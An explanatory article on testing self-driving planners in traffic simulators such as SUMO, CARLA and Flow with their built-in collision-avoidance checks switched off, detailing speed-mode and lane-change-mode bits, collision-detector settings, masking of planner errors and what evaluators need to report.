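# Testing self-driving planners with the simulator's safety checks switched off

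## How traffic simulators keep vehicles from colliding

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides speed, lane and manoeuvre. It may be a trained policy, a language model or a set of hand-written rules. Developers test planners in traffic simulators before a vehicle reaches the road, and one of the first things they look for is collisions. But some widely used simulators contain safety checks, which are rules that override or refuse a command when the simulator calculates that it is unsafe. These checks can keep the car from colliding whatever its planner decides, so evaluators often switch them off for the car under test.

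Researchers call the car under test the ego vehicle. *Traffic manager*, a tutorial for the driving simulator CARLA, uses the term for the vehicle that the user is training or controlling. All other vehicles are background traffic, which the simulator usually moves with its own driver models rather than a planner.

The tests run in a closed loop, meaning the planner's actions change what it sees next. If it brakes late, it has to cope with a smaller gap at the next moment. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded drive that its answers can't change, so the recorded car brakes on time even if the planner would have braked too late.

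SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), runs this loop in fixed time steps, one second long by default. An external planner connects through a control interface called TraCI. SUMO's reference page for that interface, *Change Vehicle State*, describes a step roughly as follows. The planner reads the positions and speeds from the end of the previous step and sends a command, such as a speed of 14 m/s. SUMO then computes each vehicle's next speed from the previous step's values and moves the vehicles.

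The simulator applies its safety checks to a speed command before the vehicle carries it out. By default, a vehicle may drive more slowly than commanded if the simulator's driver model requires it. A reply on the project's mailing list, in *A question about setSpeed command* (2021), describes the speed command as only an upper bound because the safety features are still active.

### The safe speed

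Engineers use SUMO mainly to study traffic flow, such as how queues form or how much traffic a junction can carry, and crashes usually get in the way of that. According to *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024), developers have built all of SUMO's driver models to avoid collisions under normal traffic conditions. The collision detector, according to SUMO's *Safety*, by default registers a collision as soon as the gap between two vehicles falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 m, even if the bumpers have not touched. The default driver model should never let the gap shrink that far, so registering these cases helps developers find faults in the model.

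That default is a car-following model, a rule for how a vehicle reacts to the one ahead, and it goes back to work by Stefan Krauß in the late 1990s. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, derive its central quantity from stopping distances, much as a driving school would. Call the car in front the leader. It travels at speed V and can brake with deceleration B, so it needs a distance of V²/(2B) to stop. The follower travels at speed v. It drives on for a time τ before it brakes, which takes a distance of vτ, and then brakes with deceleration b over a distance of v²/(2b). Let g be the gap between the two cars beyond the minimum gap. The follower can stop behind the leader if

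v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2B) + g.

Krauß's original work used the same deceleration for both cars, B = b. Multiplying by 2b then turns the limiting case into a quadratic equation, v² + 2bτv − (V² + 2bg) = 0. Its positive root is the safe speed, the highest speed at which the follower can still stop behind its leader:

v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + V² + 2bg).

The safe speed rises with the gap and the leader's speed, and falls as τ grows. The parameter τ is the time headway the follower wants to keep, 1 s by default. According to the SUMO documentation, it should not be read as the driver's reaction time. Users can separately set the interval at which a vehicle makes decisions.

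At each step the model sets the vehicle's speed to the lowest of three values: the safe speed, the vehicle's maximum speed, and the speed it can reach by accelerating as hard as its settings allow. It then subtracts a random amount to imitate an imperfect driver. The subtraction can only slow the vehicle, so the guarantee against collisions still holds.

The guarantee against collisions holds only under certain conditions. Krauß proved that if every vehicle starts at or below its safe speed, the update rule keeps it there. The proof doesn't cover a run that starts in an unsafe state, so SUMO takes extra care when it inserts a vehicle or lets one change lanes. The time step must also be no longer than τ, because a car cannot respond between steps, and the follower must not have better brakes than the leader. This last condition is counterintuitive, but it is needed because the inequality compares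 only the places where the two cars stop. A follower with strong brakes can stop behind a leader with weak ones and still have hit it on the way, when the leader was far from its own stopping point. SUMO avoids this by computing the leader's stopping distance as if the leader braked at least as hard as the follower, which makes the follower drive slightly slower.

### A worked example

In one example, a leader drives at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle follows it at 14 m/s. The gap is 15 m beyond the minimum gap, τ is 1 s, and both cars brake at 4.5 m/s². The planner commands the ego vehicle to hold 14 m/s.

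At that speed the ego vehicle would need 14 + 196/9 ≈ 35.8 m to stop. It has 15 + 100/9 ≈ 26.1 m. The safe speed is

v_safe = −4.5 + √(20.25 + 100 + 135) ≈ 11.5 m/s,

and SUMO silently cuts the command to about that figure. The exact number depends on the version of the formula. Krauß also devised an approximation that avoids the square root, which was slow to compute on the machines of the 1990s, and it gives 11.4 m/s. The current source code, in SUMO's *MSCFModel.cpp*, counts braking in whole time steps and arrives at about 11.7 m/s when a step lasts one second.

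The check's effect over the next few seconds matters more than the first cut in speed. Suppose the planner keeps commanding 14 m/s. Repeating the square-root calculation once a second gives speeds of about 11.5, 11.1, 10.7 and 10.5 m/s, approaching 10. The ego vehicle ends up following at the leader's speed, with a gap of Vτ = 10 m beyond the minimum, and its plotted trajectory looks like careful driving. Without the check, it closes on the leader at 4 m/s and uses up the 15 m in 3.75 s. SUMO records a collision at that point, because by default it counts any gap below the minimum as one, and the bumpers meet about 0.6 s later.

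The car ahead is one of several limits on a vehicle's speed. SUMO's *VehicleSpeed* also lists speed limits, turning angles, planned stops and junctions. Each sets an upper bound, and the vehicle drives at the lowest. At a junction, a vehicle without the right of way waits for a time window based on the car-following model's safety assumption, that a vehicle must be able to stop even if the car ahead brakes hard to a standstill. Vehicles also brake hard if necessary to avoid crossing a red light, and a commanded lane change must respect the speeds and braking distances of the surrounding cars. Users can switch each of these checks on or off separately.

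### When the limits conflict

When a commanded speed breaks several limits at once and all checks are on, SUMO gives maximum deceleration the highest priority, then the safe speed, then acceleration, according to a SUMO developer's mailing list reply in *Questions about lane change mode (0xb6) and speed mode (0xb3)* (Jakob, 2018). A car that cannot slow to its safe speed within the deceleration limit will therefore exceed that speed. A comment in the source code gives the same rule: "do not exceed max decel even if it is unsafe".

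The order of the second and third items rarely matters, because the safe speed and the acceleration limit are both upper limits on speed and the lower one applies. The serious conflict arises when an upper limit is below the lowest speed the vehicle can brake to in one step. Suppose a stopped car appears 4.5 m ahead of an ego vehicle, which is 2 m beyond the minimum gap. The ego vehicle is moving at 14 m/s and can brake at no more than 9 m/s². The safe speed is about 1.7 m/s, but in a one-second step the ego vehicle can only slow to 5 m/s. It travels 5 m in that step and hits the stopped car, even with every check switched on.

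Erdmann and Wagner recount that in SUMO's earliest version, vehicles in dangerous situations could brake as hard as they needed to, which hid a mismatch between the safe-speed formula and the way the simulator moved its cars. When the developers limited braking to realistic values, collisions appeared. They repaired the formula and later added a separate hard limit for emergency braking. The present checks therefore keep braking physically realistic and prevent collisions by acting early, so they can fail when a danger arises late.

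Most of SUMO's driver models besides the Krauß model now use this calculation too, including some that would not otherwise be guaranteed to avoid crashes, such as those for adaptive cruise control. Erdmann and Wagner describe it as "a safety feature of last resort" in these models. They also concede that a simulator without crashes is an obstacle to studying traffic safety. SUMO therefore has settings that make its drivers worse, such as errors in perceiving the gap or a τ shorter than the time step. According to the documentation, the simplest way to produce a collision is to disable the relevant checks and then override the safe speed or force an unsafe lane change from outside the simulator.

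### How rarely SUMO's own drivers collide

The best recent figures come from Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*. Liang converted real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, into SUMO road networks. The conversion program rebuilt the lanes and junctions, estimated the traffic signals that Waymo's cars had not seen, and placed the recorded vehicles on the map. SUMO then controlled the vehicles with the Krauß model. Liang randomized each vehicle's settings, with τ close to 1 s, typical braking of 2.5 m/s² and moderate driver imperfection.

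Waymo's benchmark on these scenes lasts 8 seconds and scores how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. SUMO scored 0.653. The best of the tested learned simulators, which generate traffic from patterns in recorded data, was SMART at 0.751. Liang then extended the runs to 60 seconds and counted how often vehicles collided or left the road.

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
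|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |
| SMART | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |

SMART collided slightly less often than SUMO, so the table does not show that rules prevent collisions better than learning does. SUMO's traffic also scored lower for realism. Its drivers do not nudge forward in a queue or swerve round an obstacle, and its road networks leave out driveways and car parks. Some of the vehicles counted in the figure of 0.0047 were not controlled by a SUMO driver model. When a recorded vehicle did not fit on the converted road network, Liang's program held it still or let it coast at its last recorded speed, so a few of the collisions may have nothing to do with the Krauß model.

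A SUMO vehicle with no planner, driven by the default model for a minute in scenes from real streets, very rarely hits anything. This is a useful baseline for testing planners, because a planner that sends its speed commands through the same checks gets much of this low collision rate even if its decisions are poor.

The baseline is much worse in situations designed to be dangerous. Alms and colleagues at DLR used a test from the UN regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a slower car cuts in front of the ego vehicle. They varied the speeds of both cars, the distance between them (up to 60 m) and how quickly the other car moved sideways. The car that cut in did not adjust to the ego vehicle. SUMO's adaptive cruise control model drove the ego vehicle, and the researchers compared it with four reference models, three of them from the regulation.

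SUMO's model collided in 3.3% of the low-speed cases and 9.9% of the high-speed ones, the lowest share in both groups. The regulation's model of a careful human driver collided in 25.5% and 26.9%. These percentages come from a grid of deliberately hard cases and don't measure crash rates on a road. The ranking still needs an explanation, and Alms and colleagues did not treat it as evidence in SUMO's favor, since they had tried and failed to reproduce the regulation's results.

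They give two reasons for SUMO's good record. SUMO does not model reaction times properly, so the ego vehicle in these runs could respond at every simulation step. It also knew about the lane change the moment the other car began it, however slowly that car moved across. A real car has to infer the lane change from the other car's movement, which takes time, so part of SUMO's record comes from information a real car would not have yet.

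### Checks in CARLA and Foretify

CARLA's reference page *Traffic Manager* describes the module that controls the simulator's background traffic. The module first lays out a short path ahead of each vehicle and lists the pairs of vehicles whose paths might overlap. For each pair, it extends the vehicles' outlines along their paths and checks whether the outlines overlap. If they do, it passes a hazard to a later stage, which works out the braking needed. Another stage handles traffic lights, stop signs and priority at junctions. Users can weaken these checks for a chosen vehicle, for instance by making it ignore all other vehicles or leave no safety distance. The module controls only vehicles that the user has put on autopilot, though it tracks the others so that its own can avoid them. An ego vehicle that takes its commands directly from an outside planner therefore has no such protection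 to switch off, unlike one in SUMO, where the user has to remove it.

Foretify, a commercial test tool from the company Foretellix, also gives its background vehicles collision avoidance by default. Foretellix's *Foretify's SUMO Behavioral Model Engine* explains that each vehicle runs its own mechanism, which brakes for obstacles ahead and steers to prevent a lane change into an occupied lane. The mechanism intervenes when the time to collision falls below 2 s, and it stops the vehicle from getting any closer once it is within 5 m of an obstacle ahead or 2 m of one to the side. Foretify intervenes later than SUMO. In the example above, SUMO first cuts the speed when the bumpers are more than 4 s from contact, while a Foretify vehicle with default settings could continue at 14 m/s until the cars were 8 m apart. A test author can turn the mechanism off by adding the setting avoid_collisions(false)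 to each drive that needs it, which Foretellix suggests for collision tests and emergency scenarios for driver-assistance systems. For vehicles that run on SUMO's driver models, Foretify has separate settings that correspond to SUMO's own checks, including one that enforces the safe speed.

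## What "switched off" means, setting by setting

In SUMO, a user frees the ego vehicle from the safety checks by setting two numbers through TraCI, the speed mode and the lane-change mode. Each number controls several rules at once, so two research teams can both write that they disabled the safety checks and still have run different tests. The tests may differ, for example, in whether the ego vehicle had to stop at red lights or whether it could brake harder than any real car.

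### The speed mode

The speed mode is the sum of the bits the user wants to set. Each rule has its own bit, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, and SUMO's reference page for TraCI commands lists seven.

| Bit | Worth | Rule for the ego vehicle | Setting the bit turns the rule | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stay at or below the safe speed | on | collision check |
| 1 | 2 | Respect the maximum acceleration | on | physical limit |
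| 2 | 4 | Respect the maximum deceleration | on | physical limit |
| 3 | 8 | Give way to vehicles approaching a junction | on | traffic rule |
| 4 | 16 | Brake hard rather than cross a red light | on | traffic rule |
| 5 | 32 | Give way to vehicles already inside a junction | off | traffic rule |
| 6 | 64 | Keep to the speed limit | off | traffic rule |

The default is 31 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), which puts all seven rules in force. A value of 0 lifts only the first five, because bits 5 and 6 lift their rules when they are set to 1. According to the documentation, a vehicle in mode 0 still gives way to vehicles inside a junction and keeps to the speed limit. To lift all seven rules, the user has to send 96 (32 + 64).

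The developers inverted the last two bits so that vehicles controlled by older scripts would behave as before. Earlier versions of SUMO did not define these bits, so those scripts leave them at zero. This is why the documentation describes 0 as "most checks off (legacy)". SUMO's *Changes from Version 0.19.0 to Version 0.20.0*, an older release note, announces new bits for ignoring right of way and red lights. A mode number is therefore unambiguous only when the SUMO version is also given.

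Other values lift only some of the rules. Mode 55 lifts the right-of-way rules outside and inside the junction and keeps the rest. Mode 7 lets a vehicle run a red light, and mode 39 lets it do so even when other vehicles occupy the junction.

It is less clear how far the two remaining rules restrict a planner in mode 0. In *vehicle set speed issue* (2023), a SUMO developer tested mode 32, which leaves bit 6 at zero, and found that the vehicle changed speed instantly and ignored limits. That version of SUMO may not have had bit 6 yet, but Jakob also wrote in *Disable the car following model* (2020) that the car-following model no longer takes effect once a vehicle in mode 0 receives a speed command. A planner that commands a speed at every step may therefore drive much the same in modes 0 and 96, which would differ mainly when SUMO chooses the speed itself.

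Jakob was answering a user who had set mode 0 and found that fast vehicles still slowed down behind slow ones. The user had sent no speed command, and bits 0 to 2 apply only to commanded speeds. Bits 3 to 6 take effect without a speed command. Erdmann (2020), in *Pedestrian Collision in SUMO*, gave the same answer to someone whose cars kept stopping for pedestrians, calling the speed mode "necessary but not sufficient".

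In tests where the planner controls the vehicle only part of the time, a speed command of −1 returns control to SUMO's driver model and its safety rules without changing the mode number. If the vehicle then avoids a collision before the planner's next command, that is due to the driver model.

### The lane-change mode

The lane-change mode has twelve bits, which SUMO reads in pairs. Four pairs cover the driver model's own lane changes, one pair each for following the route, letting others in, going faster and keeping right. A fifth pair covers sideways movements within a lane. For each of these five pairs, the user can forbid the movement, allow it unless it conflicts with a command, or allow it even when it does.

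The remaining pair, bits 8 and 9, contains the safety check on commanded lane changes. With all other bits at zero, it gives four modes:

| Lane-change mode | How SUMO treats a commanded lane change |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores other drivers |
| 256 | Avoids immediate collisions |
| 512 | Respects the speeds and braking distances of others |
| 768 | As 512, but does not adapt the ego vehicle's speed to make the change possible |

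The default mode, 1621, applies the same check as mode 512 and lets the driver model make all its own lane changes unless they conflict with a command. The code in SUMO's *LCOV* test-coverage report shows how the check works. The driver model marks a lane change as blocked if it classifies the change as unsafe, and adds a second mark if the vehicles would overlap. Mode 0 deletes both marks, so the change goes ahead. Mode 256 deletes them only if there is no overlap, and mode 512 leaves them in place.

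Modes 0, 256 and 512 all stop SUMO from changing lanes on its own, as a developer notes in *Lane changing in SUMO* (2022). A user who wants only that can easily choose 0 and lose the safety check as well. Jakob (2017) explained this in *Query regarding sumo behavior with lanechangemode and setspeedmode* to a student who had chosen 0 to stop automatic lane changes. The student also wanted to provoke a sideways collision, but the ego vehicle kept swapping places with the car next to it. Jakob thought this should not happen to cars already side by side and asked for a reproducible example. Until someone has explained such cases, evaluators can't assume that every unsafe lane change in mode 0 will end in a recorded collision.

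A commanded lane change also has a duration, during which the vehicle keeps attempting it. With the check on, a planner can request an unsafe change and have it carried out safely two seconds later, when a gap opens. By default, surrounding traffic adjusts its speed to help the vehicle change lanes. In modes 0, 256 and 512, the ego vehicle also adjusts its own speed to fulfill the request, so switching off the safety check does not remove all of SUMO's help.

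### Placing the vehicle directly

Some test setups compute the ego vehicle's motion in another program and use SUMO only for the surrounding traffic. These setups can place the vehicle with the commands moveTo or moveToXY, in which case a reader can learn little from the two mode numbers.

The command moveTo moves a vehicle from its lane to a given position on another part of its route. According to SUMO's documentation, "No collision checks are done". The vehicle keeps its speed and still moves in that step. The command moveToXY takes map coordinates and overwrites the vehicle's normal movement after SUMO has computed it. A vehicle placed this way at every step can therefore run into others even in speed mode 31.

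But moveToXY can itself correct the vehicle's position. The optional keepRoute setting determines how SUMO matches the coordinates to the road network. With a value of 0 or 1, SUMO always places the vehicle on a road, normally in the center of the closest lane. If the planner steers onto the verge, SUMO moves the vehicle back to the lane, so an evaluator who counts off-road driving will find none. With a value of 2, SUMO keeps the exact position, even outside the network. Testing steering requires a value of 2, or 3 if the vehicle should also stay within 100 m of its route.

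### Collision checks, traffic rules and physical limits

The safe speed and the check on commanded lane changes exist to keep vehicles apart. Red lights and speed limits are traffic rules. Right of way is harder to classify, because a car that waits at a junction obeys a rule and also avoids being hit from the side. The limits on acceleration and deceleration describe what the car can physically do. The collision detector only counts collisions, and its settings are separate from both modes.

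An evaluator may have good reasons to lift only some of these rules. The user who wrote to Erdmann wanted cars that obeyed traffic lights but did not brake for pedestrians. Mode 0 made them run red lights too. Erdmann suggested mode 30, the default without bit 0, but warned that the user's own code would then have to keep the cars from hitting the vehicle in front. Bit 0 covers both pedestrians and leading vehicles, so SUMO's speed mode cannot lift one check without the other. Mode 7 keeps the safe speed behind a leader but drops right of way and red lights, so it helps a planner avoid rear-end collisions but does much less to prevent collisions at junctions.

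The physical limits are different, because a planner should not get credit for braking harder than the car can. Modes 0 and 96 both remove these limits. Suppose a step lasts 0.1 s and the ego vehicle is moving at 14 m/s. If the planner commands a speed of zero, the vehicle stops within that step, which is a deceleration of 140 m/s², more than 14 times the acceleration of gravity. The default values for a passenger car in SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* are 4.5 m/s² for normal braking and 9 m/s² in an emergency, and SUMO's own driver models never exceed the emergency value.

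In the earlier example, a stopped car appeared 4.5 m ahead of an ego vehicle moving at 14 m/s, and the two collided even with every check switched on. Shorter time steps would not have prevented the crash, because a car braking at 9 m/s² needs about 11 m to stop from that speed. In mode 96, a planner can easily avoid the crash by setting the ego vehicle's speed to zero. By default, SUMO moves a vehicle by its new speed multiplied by the step length, so the ego vehicle stops with the full 4.5 m to spare. With the alternative "ballistic" method, which averages the old and new speeds, it travels 0.7 m.

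So a test with the checks off can make a planner look better than it is, and in this example it gives a better result than a test with them on. The effect depends on what the planner can command. If the planner chooses an acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s², that range keeps the car's motion realistic. If it chooses a target speed, nothing keeps the motion realistic, and a trained policy could learn to drive too fast and stop instantly when something appears. The step length also matters, since the same command in a one-second step amounts to only 14 m/s².

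Impossible braking can also count against the planner. A vehicle behind the ego vehicle sets its speed assuming that the ego vehicle brakes at its configured rate, 4.5 m/s² by default. At 14 m/s and a headway of one second, it follows 14 m behind, not counting the minimum gap. If the ego vehicle stops dead and the follower reacts one step of 0.1 s later, the follower must brake at about 7.8 m/s² to preserve the minimum gap. The default emergency limit allows this, but if the evaluator has set the limit to 6 m/s², the follower can't brake hard enough. The collision count then includes a rear-end crash that the ego vehicle could not have caused with real brakes.

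Unrealistic acceleration deserves the same attention, since it can let a car clear a junction before other traffic arrives. In the mailing-list thread *traci slowDown method*, one user's run contained an acceleration of 20 m/s², while SUMO's default limit is 2.6 m/s². The developer guessed that other TraCI commands had overridden the one the user asked about. The user had not meant to remove the limit, which suggests that evaluators should check the recorded accelerations as well as the settings.

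Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping bits 1 and 2 on. Mode 102 (2 + 4 + 32 + 64) turns off the safe speed check and all the traffic rules but keeps both physical limits. The documentation's examples don't include it. For most tests of collision avoidance, mode 102 seems a better choice than 96, as does mode 30 if the traffic rules should stay on.

### What the detector counts

With the checks off, the collision detector's settings start to matter a lot. By default, SUMO records a collision when the distance between two vehicles falls below the minimum gap of 2.5 m, even if they don't touch. If a planner stopped 2 m behind a truck at a traffic light, as many human drivers do, SUMO would record a collision.

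SUMO's documentation describes an option, collision.mingap-factor, that multiplies this threshold. At 0, the detector registers only physical contact. The default can mislead users who raise the minimum gap to make traffic safer, because a larger gap also raises the threshold for recording a collision. In *minGap Value* (2022), a user had raised the minimum gap and still got collisions, and the developer recommended setting the factor to 0.

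The threshold can also depend on the driver model. The code for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a common alternative to the Krauß model, handles the factor separately. According to a comment in SUMO's *MSCFModel_IDM.cpp*, IDM "may violate minGap on occasion". Two studies that use the default setting may therefore count different events if their vehicles use different driver models.

At junctions, by contrast, the default undercounts collisions. SUMO checks for collisions between vehicles on the same junction only if the user turns on the option collision.check-junctions, which is set to false by default in SUMO's source code. With the option off, a planner in mode 96 could drive straight through crossing traffic without adding to the count. Even with it on, SUMO never registers collisions on junctions of the type "unregulated". A user who wants vehicles not to brake for each other at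 a junction may well choose that type without realizing that collisions there go uncounted.

By default, SUMO issues a warning when a vehicle collides with a pedestrian, but the collision has no effect on the vehicle. SUMO writes these collisions to its collision output file, along with those between vehicles. But a script that measures collisions by counting the vehicles SUMO has removed or moved will miss every collision with a pedestrian.

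How SUMO handles a collision affects the rest of the run. By default, it teleports the rear vehicle to the next section of its route, or removes it if it is already on the last one. If the ego vehicle runs into a car, it reappears further along the route, past the car it hit, which may improve its travel time. If a background vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind, the background vehicle disappears from the scene and the ego vehicle drives on. Users can instead have SUMO remove both vehicles, only issue a warning, or do nothing. They can also have the vehicles stand still for a set time first, which blocks the road and can cause pile-ups.

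These consequences can disturb training as well as evaluation. In *Leader control problem* (2025), a thread on SUMO's mailing list, a user was training the followers in a platoon (a line of vehicles driving close together) with speed mode 0, while SUMO's IDM drove the leader. The user reported that the followers often collided early in training, and that when they hit the leader, it stopped and then crept along at almost zero speed. The followers were supposed to learn from a leader that drove normally. The reply suggested setting the collision action to "none". That would let the run continue without SUMO's response to the crash, but the user would then have to end the episode or penalize the collision in the training code.

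It is also unclear whether SUMO reports collisions involving vehicles placed with moveToXY. SUMO's *MSVehicle::Influencer Class Reference* shows that the functions for detecting and handling collisions check whether that command has affected a vehicle recently, which the code defines as within the last ten seconds. An evaluator who uses moveToXY should first stage a collision and see whether it appears in the output.

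### Flow's named modes

Many researchers never type these numbers because a framework supplies them. Flow, a framework for training driving policies by reinforcement learning in traffic simulators, gives names to five speed modes.

| Flow's label | Speed mode | Rules kept from bits 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 0 | none |
| obey_safe_speed | 1 | safe speed |
| no_collide | 7 | safe speed, acceleration, deceleration |
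| right_of_way (default) | 25 | safe speed, right of way, red lights |
| all_checks | 31 | all five |

The labels do not describe the modes very well. According to Flow's documentation, a vehicle in no_collide mode may still collide "in complex networks", presumably because the mode turns off the rules on right of way and red lights. No label corresponds to 96, so a user who wants all seven rules off has to enter that number. The label "aggressive" refers only to speed. Unless the user also changes the lane-change mode, it stays at Flow's default of 512, which keeps SUMO's full safety check on commanded lane changes.

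Flow's default speed mode, 25, enforces the safe speed but drops the limits on acceleration and deceleration. According to the documentation, this allows emergency stops and is necessary to keep custom driver models from crashing. In the stopped-car case, SUMO could cut the speed from 14 m/s to the safe speed of about 1.7 m/s in one of Flow's default 0.1 s steps, a deceleration of about 123 m/s². Cars in a default run can therefore avoid collisions by braking harder than any real car could, which makes the run's low collision count a poor baseline. If a team then switches to "aggressive" and sees more collisions, the increase shows the effect of removing braking that no real safeguard could provide.

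If a user misspells a label, Flow logs an error reporting a return to the default, but sets mode 1 instead of 25. Someone who types "agressive" and overlooks the log message gets a vehicle with the safe-speed check on and believes it is off, so the collision count will look misleadingly good.

### What authors need to report

The statement "We disabled SUMO's safety checks" doesn't give another team enough detail to repeat a test. Readers can't always find the missing details in the published scenario files, which describe the roads and vehicles, because the speed mode is set in the control script. A developer confirmed in *How to change the value of default speed mode* (2022) that users can set it only through a TraCI call.

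At a minimum, authors should state:

- the SUMO version, the step length and whether the run used the ballistic method;
- the speed mode and lane-change mode as numbers, for the ego vehicle and for background traffic, including any changes during the run;
- the command that moved the ego vehicle, how often the planner sent it, whether SUMO ever took over in between and, for moveToXY, the value of keepRoute;
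- the ego vehicle's driver model, minimum gap and limits on acceleration, normal braking and emergency braking;
- the detector's gap factor, whether it checked junctions, how the authors counted pedestrians, and what SUMO did after a collision;
- any check outside SUMO that stayed on, such as an action mask that removes unsafe options before the planner chooses.

A paper can report these settings in a few lines, for example: "The ego vehicle used speed mode 102 and lane-change mode 0, and we called setSpeed at every 0.1 s step. It used the Krauß model with a minimum gap of 2.5 m, an acceleration limit of 2.6 m/s², and braking limits of 4.5 and 9 m/s². Background traffic used speed mode 31 and lane-change mode 1621. We counted only physical contact as a collision, including at junctions, and counted pedestrian collisions from the output file. Each run ended at first contact. We used no action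 mask." Adding the SUMO version and the position-update method would complete the description.

Authors could also report the ego vehicle's highest deceleration, which they can calculate from SUMO's speed records. Readers who saw a value of 140 m/s² would know that the physical limits were off, whatever settings the authors believed they had used.

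## The argument from attribution

Attribution means crediting an outcome, such as a run without a collision, to one component of a system. Evaluators who switch off the ego vehicle's safety checks want to credit safe driving to the planner. Their argument has three steps:

1. With the checks on, either the planner or the simulator could have prevented a collision, so a collision-free run can't tell a good planner from a bad one.
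2. With the ego vehicle's checks off, only the planner stands between the car and a collision.
3. Background traffic that keeps its checks doesn't cause collisions, so any collision is the ego vehicle's fault.

If all three claims are true, the collision rate measures the planner. The first is largely right. The other two depend on the rest of the test setup, and several published studies left some other protection in place.

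### Why a safe run with the checks on proves little

In the earlier car-following example, SUMO slowed the ego vehicle although the planner kept commanding 14 m/s. A careful planner would have slowed down on its own. Neither planner would collide, so their collision counts would be the same. This is called masking, where a check hides a planner's errors by correcting them before they have consequences.

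Safety checks can make collision-free runs much weaker evidence that a planner is good. Suppose that without checks a good planner collides in 0.1% of runs and a poor one in 4%. An evaluator thinks a new planner is equally likely to be either, and then sees 100 runs without a collision. A good planner would manage this about 90% of the time and a poor one about 1.7% of the time, so the odds that the planner is good rise from even to roughly 54 to 1. If the checks were on and prevented 99% of collisions, those probabilities would be 99.9% and 96.1%, and the same 100 clean runs would raise the odds to only 1.04 to 1.

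*DURA-CPS* (2025) reports figures for a language-model planner in CARLA. A monitor checked each proposed maneuver, and an emergency brake could take over when the monitor flagged one as unsafe. Across 90 runs in six kinds of scenario, the monitor raised an alarm in 35 (38.9%), but the car collided in only 8 (8.9%). The paper attributes the difference mainly to the emergency brake.

The difference doesn't measure how many crashes were prevented, because a maneuver that the monitor flags might have ended harmlessly. Thirteen of the 35 alarms also came from one type of run, in which an attacker fed the system a "ghost obstacle". Without those runs, the monitor raised an alarm in 22 of 75 runs and the car collided in 7. Counting only collisions still makes the planner look much safer, but only runs with the brake disabled could show how many crashes the brake prevented.

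A planner's errors can also cause stop-and-go traffic, which a collision count would miss. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) had a language model drive each of 22 cars round a 230 m ring road. Every half second the model adjusted its car's target speed, and a separate safety layer limited the resulting acceleration to keep the cars from colliding. At one moment three cars had nearly the same gap ahead, between 5.0 and 5.5 m, but the model lowered the target speed by 0.1 m/s for two of them and raised it by 0.5 m/s for the third. Such inconsistent decisions narrowed the gaps until the safety layer braked, and the braking spread backwards from car to car. The average speed was 5.4 m/s, compared with 7.8 m/s when a standard car-following model drove all the cars.

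The first step of the argument is right about collision counts, but a run with the checks on can still reveal a lot. An evaluator who records both the commanded and the executed speed can see that SUMO cut the speed from 14 m/s to 11.5 m/s. A planner that keeps getting into situations where even the checks brake too late will also collide more often than one that avoids those situations.

### The highway study

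Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) give an early and unusually explicit statement of the whole argument in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, to train a policy for a straight three-lane highway. Once a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles from 60 m behind the car to 100 m ahead and picks one of seven actions: change lane to the left or right, accelerate at 1 or 2 m/s², brake at 1 or 2 m/s², or carry on as before. Collisions carry by far the largest penalty. Smaller penalties discourage getting too close to a car in the same lane, straying from the desired speed, and changing lanes or accelerating unnecessarily.

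In the SUMO experiments, the researchers disabled all of the simulator's safety mechanisms for the ego vehicle but kept them on for the other cars, and concluded that the ego vehicle must have caused any collision. Some background cars were set to drive faster than the ego vehicle, at 25 m/s, and others more slowly, at 16 or 18 m/s. The background cars could not change lanes to follow a route or to help other vehicles, so the ego vehicle had to find its own way past them.

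Makantasis and colleagues also wrote safety rules of their own, which they could switch on and off. The first rule concerns the car ahead. Let the ego vehicle drive at speed v_e behind a leader at speed v_l, and let d_max be the hardest braking the ego vehicle can manage. During a time ρ the leader covers v_l·ρ, while the ego vehicle, if it brakes, covers v_e·ρ − ½·d_max·ρ². The leader covers more ground if

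ρ > 2(v_e − v_l)/d_max.

This value is the rule's minimum time gap. If the actual gap is shorter, the rule overrides the policy and the ego vehicle brakes at d_max until it matches the leader's speed. A second rule blocks a lane change if the gap to the new leader is too short by the same measure, or if the car behind in the new lane is moving faster than the ego vehicle.

These rules are quite similar to the checks that the researchers had switched off. For an ego vehicle at 21 m/s behind a leader at 16 m/s, with SUMO's default braking of 4.5 m/s² as d_max, the rule requires a gap of 2.2 s, or about 47 m at the ego vehicle's speed. SUMO's safe-speed formula requires about 42 m, plus the minimum gap. But when the two cars drive at the same speed, the rule requires no gap. Makantasis and colleagues accept this because they assume that cars on a highway don't stop suddenly.

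Each condition had 100 scenarios of 60 seconds each. The table shows the share of scenarios with a collision and the ego vehicle's average speed. The last column covers runs in which SUMO's default model drove the ego vehicle.

| Slow cars' desired speed | Background drivers | Policy without rules | Policy with rules | SUMO's driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | perfect | 2%, 20.71 m/s | 0%, 20.62 m/s | 0%, 20.22 m/s |
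| 18 m/s | imperfect | 3%, 20.09 m/s | 0%, 20.08 m/s | 0%, 19.57 m/s |
| 16 m/s | perfect | 2%, 20.04 m/s | 0%, 19.87 m/s | 0%, 18.41 m/s |
| 16 m/s | imperfect | 4%, 19.87 m/s | 0%, 19.81 m/s | 0%, 17.67 m/s |

This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the results with and without it. The car collided in 11 of 400 scenarios without the rules and in none with them, though rates of 2 to 4% from 100 runs each are imprecise. The rules reduced the average speed by less than 1%, so the car did not become safe by driving much more slowly. With SUMO's checks on, the researchers would probably have seen few or none of the 11 collisions and could have concluded that the policy was safe without any rules.

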